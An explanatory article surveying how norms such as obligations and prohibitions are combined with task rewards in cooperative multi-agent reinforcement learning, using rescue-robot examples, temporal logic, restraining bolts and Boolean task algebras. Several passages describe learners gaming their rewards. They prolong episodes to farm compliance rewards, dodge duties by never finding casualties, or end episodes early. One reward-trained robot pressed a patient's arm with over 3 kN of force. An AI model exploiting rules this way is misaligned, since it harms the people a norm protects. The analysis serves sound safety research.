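# Combining normative constraints with task objectives in cooperative multi-agent learning

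## Cooperative learning, task rewards and norms

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (robots, vehicles, software programs) learn by trial and error to do a task together. A designer writes a reward, a number the team receives after every step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour to increase the total. People usually also expect the team to follow certain rules, even when breaking them would raise the total. Research on normative constraints studies how to specify such rules alongside the task, give them priority over it, and get a team of learners to follow them.

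*Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) uses a disaster-response team as an example. The robots must put out fires and evacuate casualties without ever harming a person. The team's task may change, but the rule against harm always applies.

### The cooperative Markov game

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, define it by these parts:

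- a set of $N$ agents;
- a set of states $S$, each a full description of the situation (where the robots, the fires and the people are);
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, with one action from every agent making up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
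- a reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game is fully cooperative when all agents have the same reward function, $R_1 = \dots = R_N = R$. Transitions and rewards depend on the joint action, so one robot's turn into a corridor can be harmless or harmful depending on what another robot does at that moment.

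Real robots rarely see the whole state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) therefore uses an extended model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which gives each agent its own observations. Each agent chooses its actions from its history, which is everything it has done and observed so far. An agent's local policy is the rule that turns its history into an action, and the agents' local policies together form the joint policy, $\pi$.

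The return is the discounted sum of the rewards the team collects. The value function gives the return to expect from a state onwards if the team follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

If the reward covers only the assigned task, the team's task objective is the expected return from the start. Finding the joint policy that maximises this return is very hard when each agent sees only its own part of the environment. The computation grows polynomially with the size of the problem for a single agent with a full view, but Amato puts the worst case for a partially observed team at essentially doubly exponential, so practical methods use approximations.

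### How a team learns

Most of the algorithms descend from two methods for one agent. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it moves the estimate a little towards what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

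Here $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network that assigns a probability to each action, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters to make actions followed by a high return more probable.

Under mild conditions, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values for a single agent that fully observes its environment. This guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at the same time, because each agent's environment then includes other agents whose behaviour keeps changing. A shared reward also makes credit assignment difficult. If one robot rescues a casualty while another drives in circles, both receive the same reward, which doesn't indicate which robot earned it.

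Such learning can often reach a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. When agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but there may be worse ones. Suppose two robots can lift a stretcher only together. If both go to the east wing, the team earns 10; if both go to the west wing, it earns 4; and if they split up, it earns nothing. Going west together is an equilibrium because a robot that switches alone reduces the team's reward from 4 to 0. Amato makes the same point about a family of methods in which agents update one after another. These methods are guaranteed to reach only some Nash equilibrium, good or bad, and even that guarantee holds only when the agents see the full state. A proof that training converges is therefore weak evidence that the team does its job well, and no evidence that it follows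 any rule the reward leaves out.

The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has access to every agent's observations and actions, and often to the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. Some methods use the extra information to learn a value estimate for each agent and combine the estimates into a value for the team. Others train a central critic, whose scores for joint actions are used to train the separate policies. The extra information does not always help. Amato reports that methods with a central critic often do about as well as fully separate learners, and sometimes worse. The change in conditions after training matters a good deal for rules of conduct, because a simulator can register every time a robot endangers someone, including a person the robot cannot see,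 while a robot in a real building has only its own sensors.

### One reward or several

A single shared reward is one end of a range. Du and colleagues' review also covers teams in which each agent has its own, possibly private, reward and the aim is to raise the average. Further along the range are mixed-motive games, in which agents pursue their own rewards but need one another to do well. Individual rewards are easier to learn from because they reflect each agent's own actions more clearly. But they also create social dilemmas, in which choices that are sensible for each agent leave the whole group worse off, and there are many poor equilibria where learning can get stuck.

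A result found at one point in this range may not hold at another. In the social dilemmas of *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), groups earned over 30% more when agents partly pursued personal or sub-team goals than when everyone pursued the goals of the whole population. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) varies the reward arrangement while keeping the algorithm and environment fixed. In a negotiation game, one algorithm ended with negative returns in three of seven training runs when rewards were private, and with returns of about 24,000 when each agent's reward included its partners' payoffs. For some other pairs of algorithm and environment, including the partners' payoffs made the learned policy worse. With only seven runs, the failure rates are rough, but the kind of failure also differed between the two arrangements.

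Language-model agents show a similar gap without any training in the task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served every user. Teams did worse in all four environments. In the environment where researchers shared an overnight computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other reached 30% of the best achievable value, while the coordinator reached 64%. The coordinator differs from the teams in two ways, because it has a single set of goals to balance and holds every request in one place. Even with separate goals, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a lead agent instructed to rank the jobs by value.

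### Tasks and norms

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission concerning how agents ought to behave. These three categories come from deontic logic, the logic of duties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) applies them to learning agents, with examples ranging from traffic law to queuing in public. Unlike a physical limit, a norm can be violated. For example, a robot can enter a room despite a no-entry sign, but not if the door is locked.

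Researchers disagree about how much room that leaves. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, treat norms as mutual expectations that a member of a system may depart from if it can justify doing so. Rosen treats them as requirements on the joint policy that take priority over the task and that nobody may trade away. The strict reading is natural for "never harm a person" but harder to apply to Rosen's other example, "minimise collateral damage", because damage comes in degrees and a team could always put a little more effort into avoiding it.

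*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates task rewards from norms in 98 trolley-problem environments for a single agent. In one, a robot has to reach a green square while a trolley heads for five people. It can let the trolley run, divert it so that three die, or push one bystander onto the track to save the five. The standard reward is −1 for each step, +100 for reaching the square and −100 if the robot comes to harm, regardless of how many people die. The environment reports those events separately, and the benchmark computes a moral score from them, so a policy can do very well at the task and visibly fail on the norms.

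### What one hand-tuned reward hides

When a prohibition is expressed only as a penalty in the task reward, whether the team respects it depends on how much reward the team can gain by violating it. Suppose a rescue team earns 10 points for each casualty it brings out and loses 50 for each person it injures. A short cut through a crowded corridor would let the team save two more casualties, with a 30% chance of injuring someone. The expected gain is 20 − 15 = 5, so a team that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Raising the penalty to 100 changes the expected gain to 20 − 30 = −10, and the team avoids the short cut. But if the short cut would save four more casualties, the expected gain is 40 − 30 = 10, and the team takes it despite the higher penalty.

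Four rescued casualties may be worth that risk, but the emergency service should make that judgement openly, and here it is settled by two numbers an engineer chose. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) raise this and several other objections in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The engineer sets the weights by trial and error and sees only a few of the possible trade-offs. Doubling a weight need not double the outcome it stands for. The resulting behaviour is also hard to explain. If a single-reward robot breaks a vase, the only available explanation is that the alternative scored 3.451 lower, which doesn't show whether the dog, the vase or the schedule made the difference.

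Hand-tuning is nonetheless common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors described how they had chosen their reward, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards this way and found that they tended to rate each action on its own, although the algorithm maximises the sum. For example, a reward of one point per step, which looks small beside a single penalty of 50, adds up to 100 over a hundred steps.

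The problem remains when language models design the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes the reward, checks the trained behaviour and revises the reward. Most of the rewards were still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients. One robot trained this way to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

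A norm's weight can also be chosen to keep training stable rather than to reflect how serious a violation is. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains a therapy chatbot on scores for counselling skill minus a safety penalty, and tests penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The two largest weights often destabilised training, so *TherapyGym* uses 0.1.

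All of this evidence on reward tuning comes from single agents, and there is no reason to expect tuning to be easier for a team. The evidence also doesn't rule out numerical weights altogether. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example of aims that categorically outrank others, and argues that there is in general no straightforward way to write them as one reward. It may still be possible to derive weights from the ranking instead of guessing them, and Rosen is working on this.

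### What is written, ranked and enforced

Approaches to combining norms with task objectives differ in what they specify, how they rank the parts, and how they make agents comply. The normative specification lists the norms in force and any order of priority the designer gives them, while the intention specification describes what the agents are meant to achieve. Keeping the two separate lets a designer change the task without revising the norms.

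There are three main ways to rank norms and task reward. Strict priority, or lexicographic order, uses task reward only to choose among joint policies that do equally well on every norm. A weighted sum combines norms and task reward into one number, so a large gain on one part can offset a loss on another unless the weights are big enough to prevent it. A violation budget caps the expected amount of norm violation and lets the team maximize task reward under that cap. Rosen's planned Team Morality Chains use strict priority and rank the task reward last.

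Enforcement is whatever makes agents comply: changed rewards, a learning algorithm that respects the ranking, blocked actions, a supervisor at run time, or sanctions after a violation. The choice affects how a written norm works in practice. Alcaraz warns that penalising violations during learning does not guarantee what the agent has learned. Amato's survey of safe methods for teams separates those that limit the expected cost of a joint policy, under which individual violations can still occur, from those that stop unsafe actions at every step. A shield, for example, restricts or corrects the agents' actions as they choose them, and its designer first needs a formal statement of what counts as unsafe.

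## How a norm is written so that a learner can use it

A learning algorithm can use a rule such as "keep the stairs clear" only after someone turns it into a test that a program can run after every step. The test must detect when the team breaks the rule, and for many rules that depends on something that happened minutes earlier. Nearly all the research on such tests concerns a single agent, although it is easy to imagine such rules for a team of rescue robots.

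### Kinds of norm

A conditional obligation has a trigger and a target. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, writes it $O(\alpha \mid \beta)$, meaning that $\alpha$ is obligatory whenever $\beta$ holds. A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, $O(\neg\alpha \mid \beta)$. Some obligations also have a deadline. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), distinguish duties to achieve something before the deadline from duties to maintain something until it arrives. (A restraining bolt is an add-on that steers a learner with extra rewards or penalties.) A rescue team might work under norms such as these:

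- Obligation: while two robots carry a stretcher, both must keep their warning lights on.
- Prohibition: two robots may not be on the same staircase at once, because together they block people who are leaving.
- Permission: two robots may share a staircase if they are carrying a stretcher between them.
- Achievement obligation: once any robot finds a casualty, a robot with a medical kit must get there before the ten-minute alarm.
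- Maintenance obligation: once the team opens a fire door, a robot must stay beside it until the last evacuee is through.
- Contrary-to-duty obligation: if two robots do block a staircase, the lower one must back out at once.

The permission acts only as an exception to the prohibition, so a team cannot violate the permission, even by never using it.

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when somebody breaks another norm. Logicians have studied such obligations for decades, and a much-cited example is Forrester's "gentle murder": you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to do it gently. Neufeld distinguishes two readings. In a compensatory case, keeping the second norm makes up for breaking the first, as paying a fine may. In a sub-ideal case, the violation still counts, and the second norm only stops things from getting worse. The staircase rule is sub-ideal, since backing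 out promptly does not permit the robots to block the stairs as often as they like.

Rulebooks also contain definitions, which Neufeld calls constitutive norms. For example, driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding. For the rescue team, somebody has to decide whether a robot on the landing counts as being on the staircase.

### Violations as formulas

A labelling function is the component that reports which relevant facts hold at each step, such as "casualty found" or "robot 2 is on the stairs". Its reports over one episode, a single run of the task, form a trace. Linear temporal logic is a language for describing traces, and the version for finite traces, LTLf, suits episodes that end. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

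- $\Diamond p$ is true if $p$ holds now or at some later step;
- $\Box p$ is true if $p$ holds now and at every later step;
- $p\,U\,q$ is true if $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every step until then.

Neufeld and colleagues describe each norm by the condition under which an agent has broken it. With $d$ for the deadline, the conditions are:

| Norm | Violation condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
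| $\alpha$ is obligatory when $\beta$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ | At some step the trigger holds and $\alpha$ does not |
| After $\beta$, achieve $\alpha$ before $d$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha\,U\,d))$ | The deadline arrives and $\alpha$ has not happened since the trigger |
| After $\beta$, maintain $\alpha$ until $d$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg d\,U\,\neg\alpha))$ | $\alpha$ lapses and the deadline has not come first |

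The formulas specify details that the English leaves open. A medic who reaches the casualty on the same step the alarm sounds is too late. If the episode ends before the alarm, there is no violation, however long the casualty has been waiting. A team that can end episodes early can therefore escape the duty, unless the designer also treats the end of the episode as a deadline.

### One norm from formula to penalty

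The casualty norm needs three labels: *found*, *medic* (a robot with a medical kit is with the casualty) and *alarm*. Its violation condition is

$$\Diamond\big(\textit{found} \wedge (\neg\textit{medic}\;U\;\textit{alarm})\big)$$

Standard algorithms translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads the labels. This formula needs three states. The automaton starts in *idle*, when no duty is open. A *found* label moves it to *pending*, unless a medic is already there. From *pending*, a *medic* label takes it back to *idle*, and an *alarm* label takes it to *violated*. In an episode where help comes late, this happens:

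| Step | Labels | Automaton | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | stays idle | 0 |
| 2 | *found* | idle → pending | 0 |
| 3 | none | stays pending | 0 |
| 4 | *alarm* | pending → violated, then reset to idle | $r$ |
| 5 | *medic* | stays idle | 0 |

The learner receives the automaton's state $q$ along with the state of the building, $s$. It needs both, because the robots can stand in exactly the same places with or without an open duty, and they should behave differently in the two cases. Writing $v_i = 1$ when a step completes a violation of norm $i$, and $v_i = 0$ otherwise, the new reward is

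$$R'(q, s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_i r_i\, v_i(q_i, s, \mathbf{a})$$

Neufeld and colleagues define this for one agent. The construction works equally well with a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, provided a single learner controls all the robots and observes the full state.

The reset is necessary because a condition that begins with $\Diamond$ stays true once it becomes true. Without a reset, the automaton would remain in *violated* for the rest of the episode, and further violations would have no effect. For an achievement obligation or one without a deadline, the automaton returns to its starting state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. If a robot leaves the fire door, for example, the team receives a penalty at every step until a robot returns.

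Because the casualty norm resets, no duty is open after step 4, and the team no longer has a normative reason to go to the casualty. If late help is better than none, the designer must add a contrary-to-duty obligation triggered by the missed deadline.

Each norm with a memory enlarges the learner's problem. The combined state space is the product $Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_N \times S$, where $Q_i$ is the set of states of automaton $i$. Because of the reset, the casualty automaton rests only in *idle* or *pending*, so ten such norms turn each state of the building into as many as $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. An obligation without a deadline adds no states, because its automaton stores no history. As written, the casualty norm does not distinguish between casualties, so one medic's visit ends the duty towards everyone found so far. Tracking five casualties separately takes five automata, which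 multiply the building's states by up to 32. A complicated formula may also produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Running an automaton takes little computation, because the program looks up each move in a table and does no logical reasoning during training.

### What temporal logic cannot express

These formulas identify violations. None of them means "the team ought to", and Neufeld proves that no formula of linear temporal logic can. Suppose there were a general way to write "$\alpha$ is obligatory when $\beta$" as a formula that a trace satisfies exactly when it complies with the norm. The formula's negation would then mean "$\alpha$ is not obligatory when $\beta$", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace would comply with it and satisfy the negation. A trace that complies with the obligation would therefore satisfy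 both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

The proof bears on an older dispute over whether temporal logic is suited to representing norms. Governatori argued in 2015 that it is not, and Alechina and colleagues replied in 2018 with formulas that handled Governatori's test case. According to Neufeld, the two sides meant different things by representing a norm. Governatori wanted formulas that work as rules, while Alechina and colleagues accepted formulas that only describe the traces that comply. Such descriptions are enough for a designer who just needs to detect violations.

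Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been violated, have no effect when each norm is written as $\Box(\beta \to \alpha)$ and the formulas are joined with "and". Suppose the combined formula requires that two robots never block the stairs, and that the lower one backs out whenever they do. The stairs stay clear in every trace that satisfies the formula, so the second requirement never applies, and deleting it doesn't change which traces satisfy the formula. Once the robots have blocked the stairs, the whole formula is false for that episode whatever they do next, so a learner that maximises the probability of satisfying it has no reason to back out. The designer could instead accept either clear stairs or a prompt retreat, but then the prohibition becomes redundant.

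Neufeld works out both versions by hand for a merchant in a small computer game who collects wood and ore and carries them to a market. The merchant must keep out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack there, must hand over the goods. Under the strict formula, the merchant can never leave the area around home, because every route leads through danger. Under the loose formula, the merchant goes through two dangerous areas, although the second was avoidable.

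Separate penalties solve the problem. In the 2024 experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant lost 5 points for being in a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to unload its goods during an attack. After 5,000 training episodes, it unloaded its goods in the dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the other. The reset again mattered, because without it the merchant would have ignored the prohibition at the second area once it had incurred the penalty at the first.

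### Restraining bolts and paying for compliance

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of attaching such rules to a learner from outside, using a "restraining bolt" named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The agent and the bolt have separate sensors. The agent observes what it needs for its task, while the bolt observes the facts that its formulas mention and runs the automata. The bolt then gives the agent the automata's current states and an extra reward when a formula is satisfied.

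One of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples is a robot serving at a party. It earns a reward for each delivery but cannot tell guests apart or remember what each has had. The bolt can do both, and it rewards the robot for serving everybody exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. In another example, they fitted the same bolt to two players of the video game Breakout, only one of which could shoot. Both learned, in different ways, to clear the bricks from left to right, as the bolt's formula required.

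De Giacomo and colleagues also prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy without access to the bolt's facts. One step of the proof assumes that those facts don't help predict what happens next once the agent's own state and the automata's states are known. That assumption looks doubtful in the party example, where a guest who is under age at one step is still under age at the next and the robot cannot know this.

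Rewarding an agent for satisfying a norm's formula works badly for conditional norms. A merchant that stays away from trees satisfies "never cut wood" and so collects the reward at every step. Neufeld and colleagues found that agents trained this way prolonged the episode to collect more reward and got stuck going in circles.

They show with a small example that no choice of reward need fix this. The merchant earns 50 points for gathering wood or ore and 100 for each item it unloads at the market. The bolt pays $r$ for every step on which the merchant has not cut wood, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Cutting a tree brings 50 points immediately and 100 more at the market six steps later, but forfeits one payment of $r$. The merchant could also stay in a dangerous area for 15 steps, trying in vain to escape, and lose 50 points at the end. That would earn it five more payments than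 the lawful trip. For the merchant to prefer the lawful trip to both alternatives, $r$ must satisfy

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103.1 \quad\text{and}\quad r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4)} \approx 60.0$$

No number does. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the task.

Neufeld and colleagues propose a version called the normative restraining bolt, which gives no reward for compliance and subtracts $r$ for each violation. In the example, the lower bound of 103.1 stays and the upper bound disappears, because the agent is no longer rewarded for standing still. An exception is written as a reward that cancels the penalty. A merchant that lost 100 points for cutting wood, but got them back if it had none yet, cut exactly one tree. The two amounts have to match, because a reward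 larger than the penalty would give the agent a reason to seek out the exception.

Agents can also avoid the penalty for violating a conditional duty by never triggering the duty. A rescue team that faces a large penalty for late help, for example, can avoid it by not finding casualties. The reward for rescues has to be large enough to make searching worthwhile despite the risk of a penalty.

The 2024 experiments set the penalties by trial and error, the same practice that makes ordinary reward design unreliable. In a follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective and derive the penalties from a ranking of the norms. The learner's goal is a maximally compliant policy, one that does as well as possible on every norm at once. They prove that such a policy minimises the discounted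 number of violations of each norm. It exists only when the norms never force a choice between them; otherwise the ranking has to decide. Because later violations are discounted, postponing one can look almost as good as preventing it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation 20 steps away counts for about 12% of an immediate one.

### Norms as probability thresholds

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the norm separate from the reward. They use expected act utilitarianism, a logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds under the actions with the highest expected value. They state the content of a duty in a probabilistic temporal logic, for example "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard on the way". In principle the duty follows from a value function, but Makarova and Abbas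 write it down directly and leave the value function unspecified.

Their algorithm, for a single agent, starts from a policy that meets the threshold. At each state, it finds the actions that keep the probability high enough and switches to the one that is best for the task. It repeats this until nothing changes. The final policy meets the threshold but may be only a local optimum, meaning that no change of action at a single state would improve it, though a quite different policy might be better. This happened in the larger of the two test environments, which has six states. Occasional random choices helped the algorithm escape local optima, but for the hazard norm, even with the best setting, it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

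Unlike a normative restraining bolt, this approach has no penalty to tune. The threshold is also easy to interpret, and Makarova and Abbas point out that engineers can often take it from component failure rates. However, the algorithm needs to know the environment's transition probabilities, which a learner with a bolt does not. The hazard norm also allows up to 15% of runs to fail but doesn't specify how a robot that has entered the hazard should limit the damage. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work, and their model treats other agents as part of the environment's randomness. A rule about what two robots do together therefore becomes a rule for one robot, with the other's behaviour taken as given.

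### Labels for what a team does together

A norm can refer only to what the labelling function outputs. Neufeld's 2023 dissertation labelled only states, so it had to describe each action by the change it causes. This doesn't work for a norm that requires a driver to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. The other car may correct its course without hearing a horn, or fail to correct it despite hearing one, so its movement doesn't show whether the driver sounded the horn. The later papers let formulas refer to actions directly.

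For a team, the labelling function must take the joint action as an input, $L(s, \mathbf{a})$. If two robots step onto an empty staircase from opposite ends at the same moment, the violation can be detected only by comparing their moves. Omissions are even harder to detect. To establish that no medic has reached a casualty, the labelling function needs the position of every robot with a medical kit, because a medic may have arrived without a particular robot seeing it.

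During centralised training, a simulator can supply all these labels. After training, the information robots need depends on the norm. A prohibition without a deadline doesn't depend on past events, so the robots no longer need its labels, though they still need to observe enough to stay out of each other's way. For the casualty norm, every robot that might have to respond needs to know when the automaton is in *pending*.

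*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one way to share such information in a team. It deals with task rewards, but the same arrangement could work for norms. Each agent has its own automaton and local labelling function, and the local functions together must output the same events as the team-level one. When an agent's function outputs an event shared with other agents, the agent updates its automaton only after confirming that their functions have output it too. The robots on the staircase could detect their violation this way if they can communicate at that moment.

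### When the labels are wrong

Outside a simulator, labels come from sensors and image classifiers, which make mistakes. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define a noisy labelling function as one that gives each fact a probability. One of their examples is a sensor that detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it is not. Only 2 of the 108 squares on the map have a coffee machine, so when the sensor fires it is right with probability

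$$\frac{0.99 \times 2/108}{0.99 \times 2/108 + 0.01 \times 106/108} \approx 0.65$$

Violations of a serious norm should be much rarer than encounters with coffee machines. If a violation occurred on one step in a thousand, an equally good sensor would be right only about 9% of the times it fired, so most penalties would be for violations that never happened.

Errors also persist, because an automaton carries its state forward. If the labelling function wrongly reports *medic*, the automaton returns to *idle* and the team has no record of the casualty who is still waiting. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for a single mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. If the robot is 60% confident that a square holds gold and treats this as a fact, it may dig up pyrite and set off for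 the depot.

Li and colleagues show that the seemingly natural remedy of keeping a probability for each automaton state can go badly wrong if each report counts as fresh evidence. Suppose a camera gives a 30% chance that a bundle of blankets is a casualty. After ten looks at the same bundle, a program that treats them as independent puts the chance at $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$, although the later looks added no information. In principle, Li and colleagues get better results from a model that estimates the automaton's state directly from the whole history. Of the three methods they compare, it is the only one that remains consistent when the agent cannot observe the full state, as is normal for a member of a team.

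If four robots must all confirm an event, and each independently detects it 99% of the time, the team registers it about 96% of the time. Robots that run the same image classifier tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among robots whose errors are independent.

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests single agents under the conditions a deployed system would face by training them with perfect labels, then corrupting the labels at random and measuring how far performance falls. If the operator counted violations with the same faulty labels, a fall in compliance would be harder to notice than a fall in task performance, because the forgotten casualty would be logged as one a medic had reached in time. To find such cases, the operator needs an independent record, such as the simulator's true state or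 a person's review of the video.

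## How the team's task is specified

Labels such as "robot 2 is on the stairs" can describe the task as well as the norms. People other than the author should be able to read and check an intention specification, but they can rarely do this with a tuned reward. A designer can instead list the acceptable end states or write a state machine that tracks the stages of the job. If learning still needs a more detailed reward, the designer can use a plain statement of the task to choose which detailed reward to keep.

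### Tasks as sets of end states

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, define a single agent's task by the end states it should reach. They call the possible end states goals. All tasks give the same rewards on the way to a goal. At the goal itself, a task gives a high reward $r_{\mathcal U}$ if it wants that goal and a low reward $r_\varnothing$ if it does not. Tasks can then be combined with the three Boolean operators:

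- $M_1$ OR $M_2$ takes the higher of the two rewards at each goal, so it wants every goal that either task wants.
- $M_1$ AND $M_2$ takes the lower reward, so it wants only the goals that both tasks want.
- NOT $M$ gives $r_{\mathcal U} + r_\varnothing - r_M$, which swaps the wanted and unwanted goals.

Suppose a rescue robot can end its run in four places: a west exit, an east exit, a storeroom and a charging station. The east exit and the storeroom are in zone B. The robot has learned two base tasks, Exit (end at either exit) and Zone B (end at either place in zone B). The instruction "reach the exit and not zone B" becomes Exit AND NOT Zone B, which only the west exit satisfies.

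The robot receives a reward of −0.1 for each move. The run ends when the robot chooses to stay in one of the four places, which earns 2 if that place is a goal of the task and −0.1 if it is not. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) use the same rewards in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*.

Ordinary value functions are not enough to combine the tasks. From the robot's starting point, the value of Exit is 1.7, because the east exit is three moves away. The value of NOT Zone B is 1.6, because the charging station is four moves away. Neither number contains any information about the west exit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn an extended value function $\bar Q(s, g, a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then heading for a particular goal $g$. A large penalty for ending anywhere else keeps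 the estimates for different goals apart. The extended functions combine in the same way as the rewards:

$$\bar Q_{M_1 \vee M_2} = \max(\bar Q_{M_1}, \bar Q_{M_2}), \qquad \bar Q_{M_1 \wedge M_2} = \min(\bar Q_{M_1}, \bar Q_{M_2}), \qquad \bar Q_{\neg M} = (\bar Q_{\mathcal U} + \bar Q_\varnothing) - \bar Q_M$$

Here $\bar Q_{\mathcal U}$ belongs to the task that wants every goal and $\bar Q_\varnothing$ to the task that wants none. With the best first move towards each place, the values are:

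| Place | Moves | Exit | Zone B | NOT Zone B | Exit AND NOT Zone B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West exit | 8 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | **1.2** |
| East exit (zone B) | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Storeroom (zone B) | 5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Charging station | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

For example, the east exit's value under NOT Zone B is (1.7 − 0.4) − 1.7 = −0.4. Without further training, the robot goes to the west exit, which has the highest value in the last column.

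The result is exact because the best route to a given goal is the same for every task. Each value is therefore the penalty for taking that route plus the reward at its end, so the smaller of two values is the one with the smaller end reward. Some earlier methods averaged the tasks instead. Averaging gives the east exit 0.65, so if the west exit were 15 moves away and worth only 0.5, the robot would end up in zone B.

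Two base tasks are enough to tell four goals apart, and their combinations cover all 16 possible tasks. $K$ base tasks yield up to $2^{2^K}$ combinations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method with neural networks in a video game, where an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later proved that two extended value functions suffice for any number of goals if actions have predictable results. For each goal, the agent takes its values from $\bar Q_{\mathcal U}$ if that goal is desirable in the task and from $\bar Q_\varnothing$ otherwise.

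The proofs assume that all tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and that their rewards differ only at the goals. The full algebra also allows only two different end rewards, so a task cannot treat one unwanted goal as worse than another. The proofs also require each action to have a single, certain result. If the floor is slippery, the best route to "either exit" may keep both exits within reach without being the best route to either one. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of goals needs a different action, which for 16 goals means 65,535 cases. But with four goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that combined policies stayed at or very near the optimum when the agent sometimes slipped. With 16 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found a gap from the optimum that widened as slips became more frequent.

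### One expression for each agent

Rosen is extending this single-agent algebra to teams by giving each agent its own Boolean expression. Robot 1 might have the task Exit AND NOT Zone B while robot 2 has the task Storeroom. Anyone who reads the two lines can see what each robot is supposed to do, even if the robots have different abilities. (MOISE+MARL, a framework discussed later, divides the work into roles and missions.)

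*Optimal Task Generalisation in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Rosen and four colleagues, presents GOLeMM, the published part of this work. With GOLeMM, the team of agents learns a goal-oriented value function for one task. It can then work out the optimal joint policy for any other task in the same family, given only each agent's end rewards in the old and new tasks. In a small environment, GOLeMM covered the whole family of tasks, while the comparison methods learned only a small part of it. GOLeMM also generalised better than a comparison method in a continuous environment that required neural networks.

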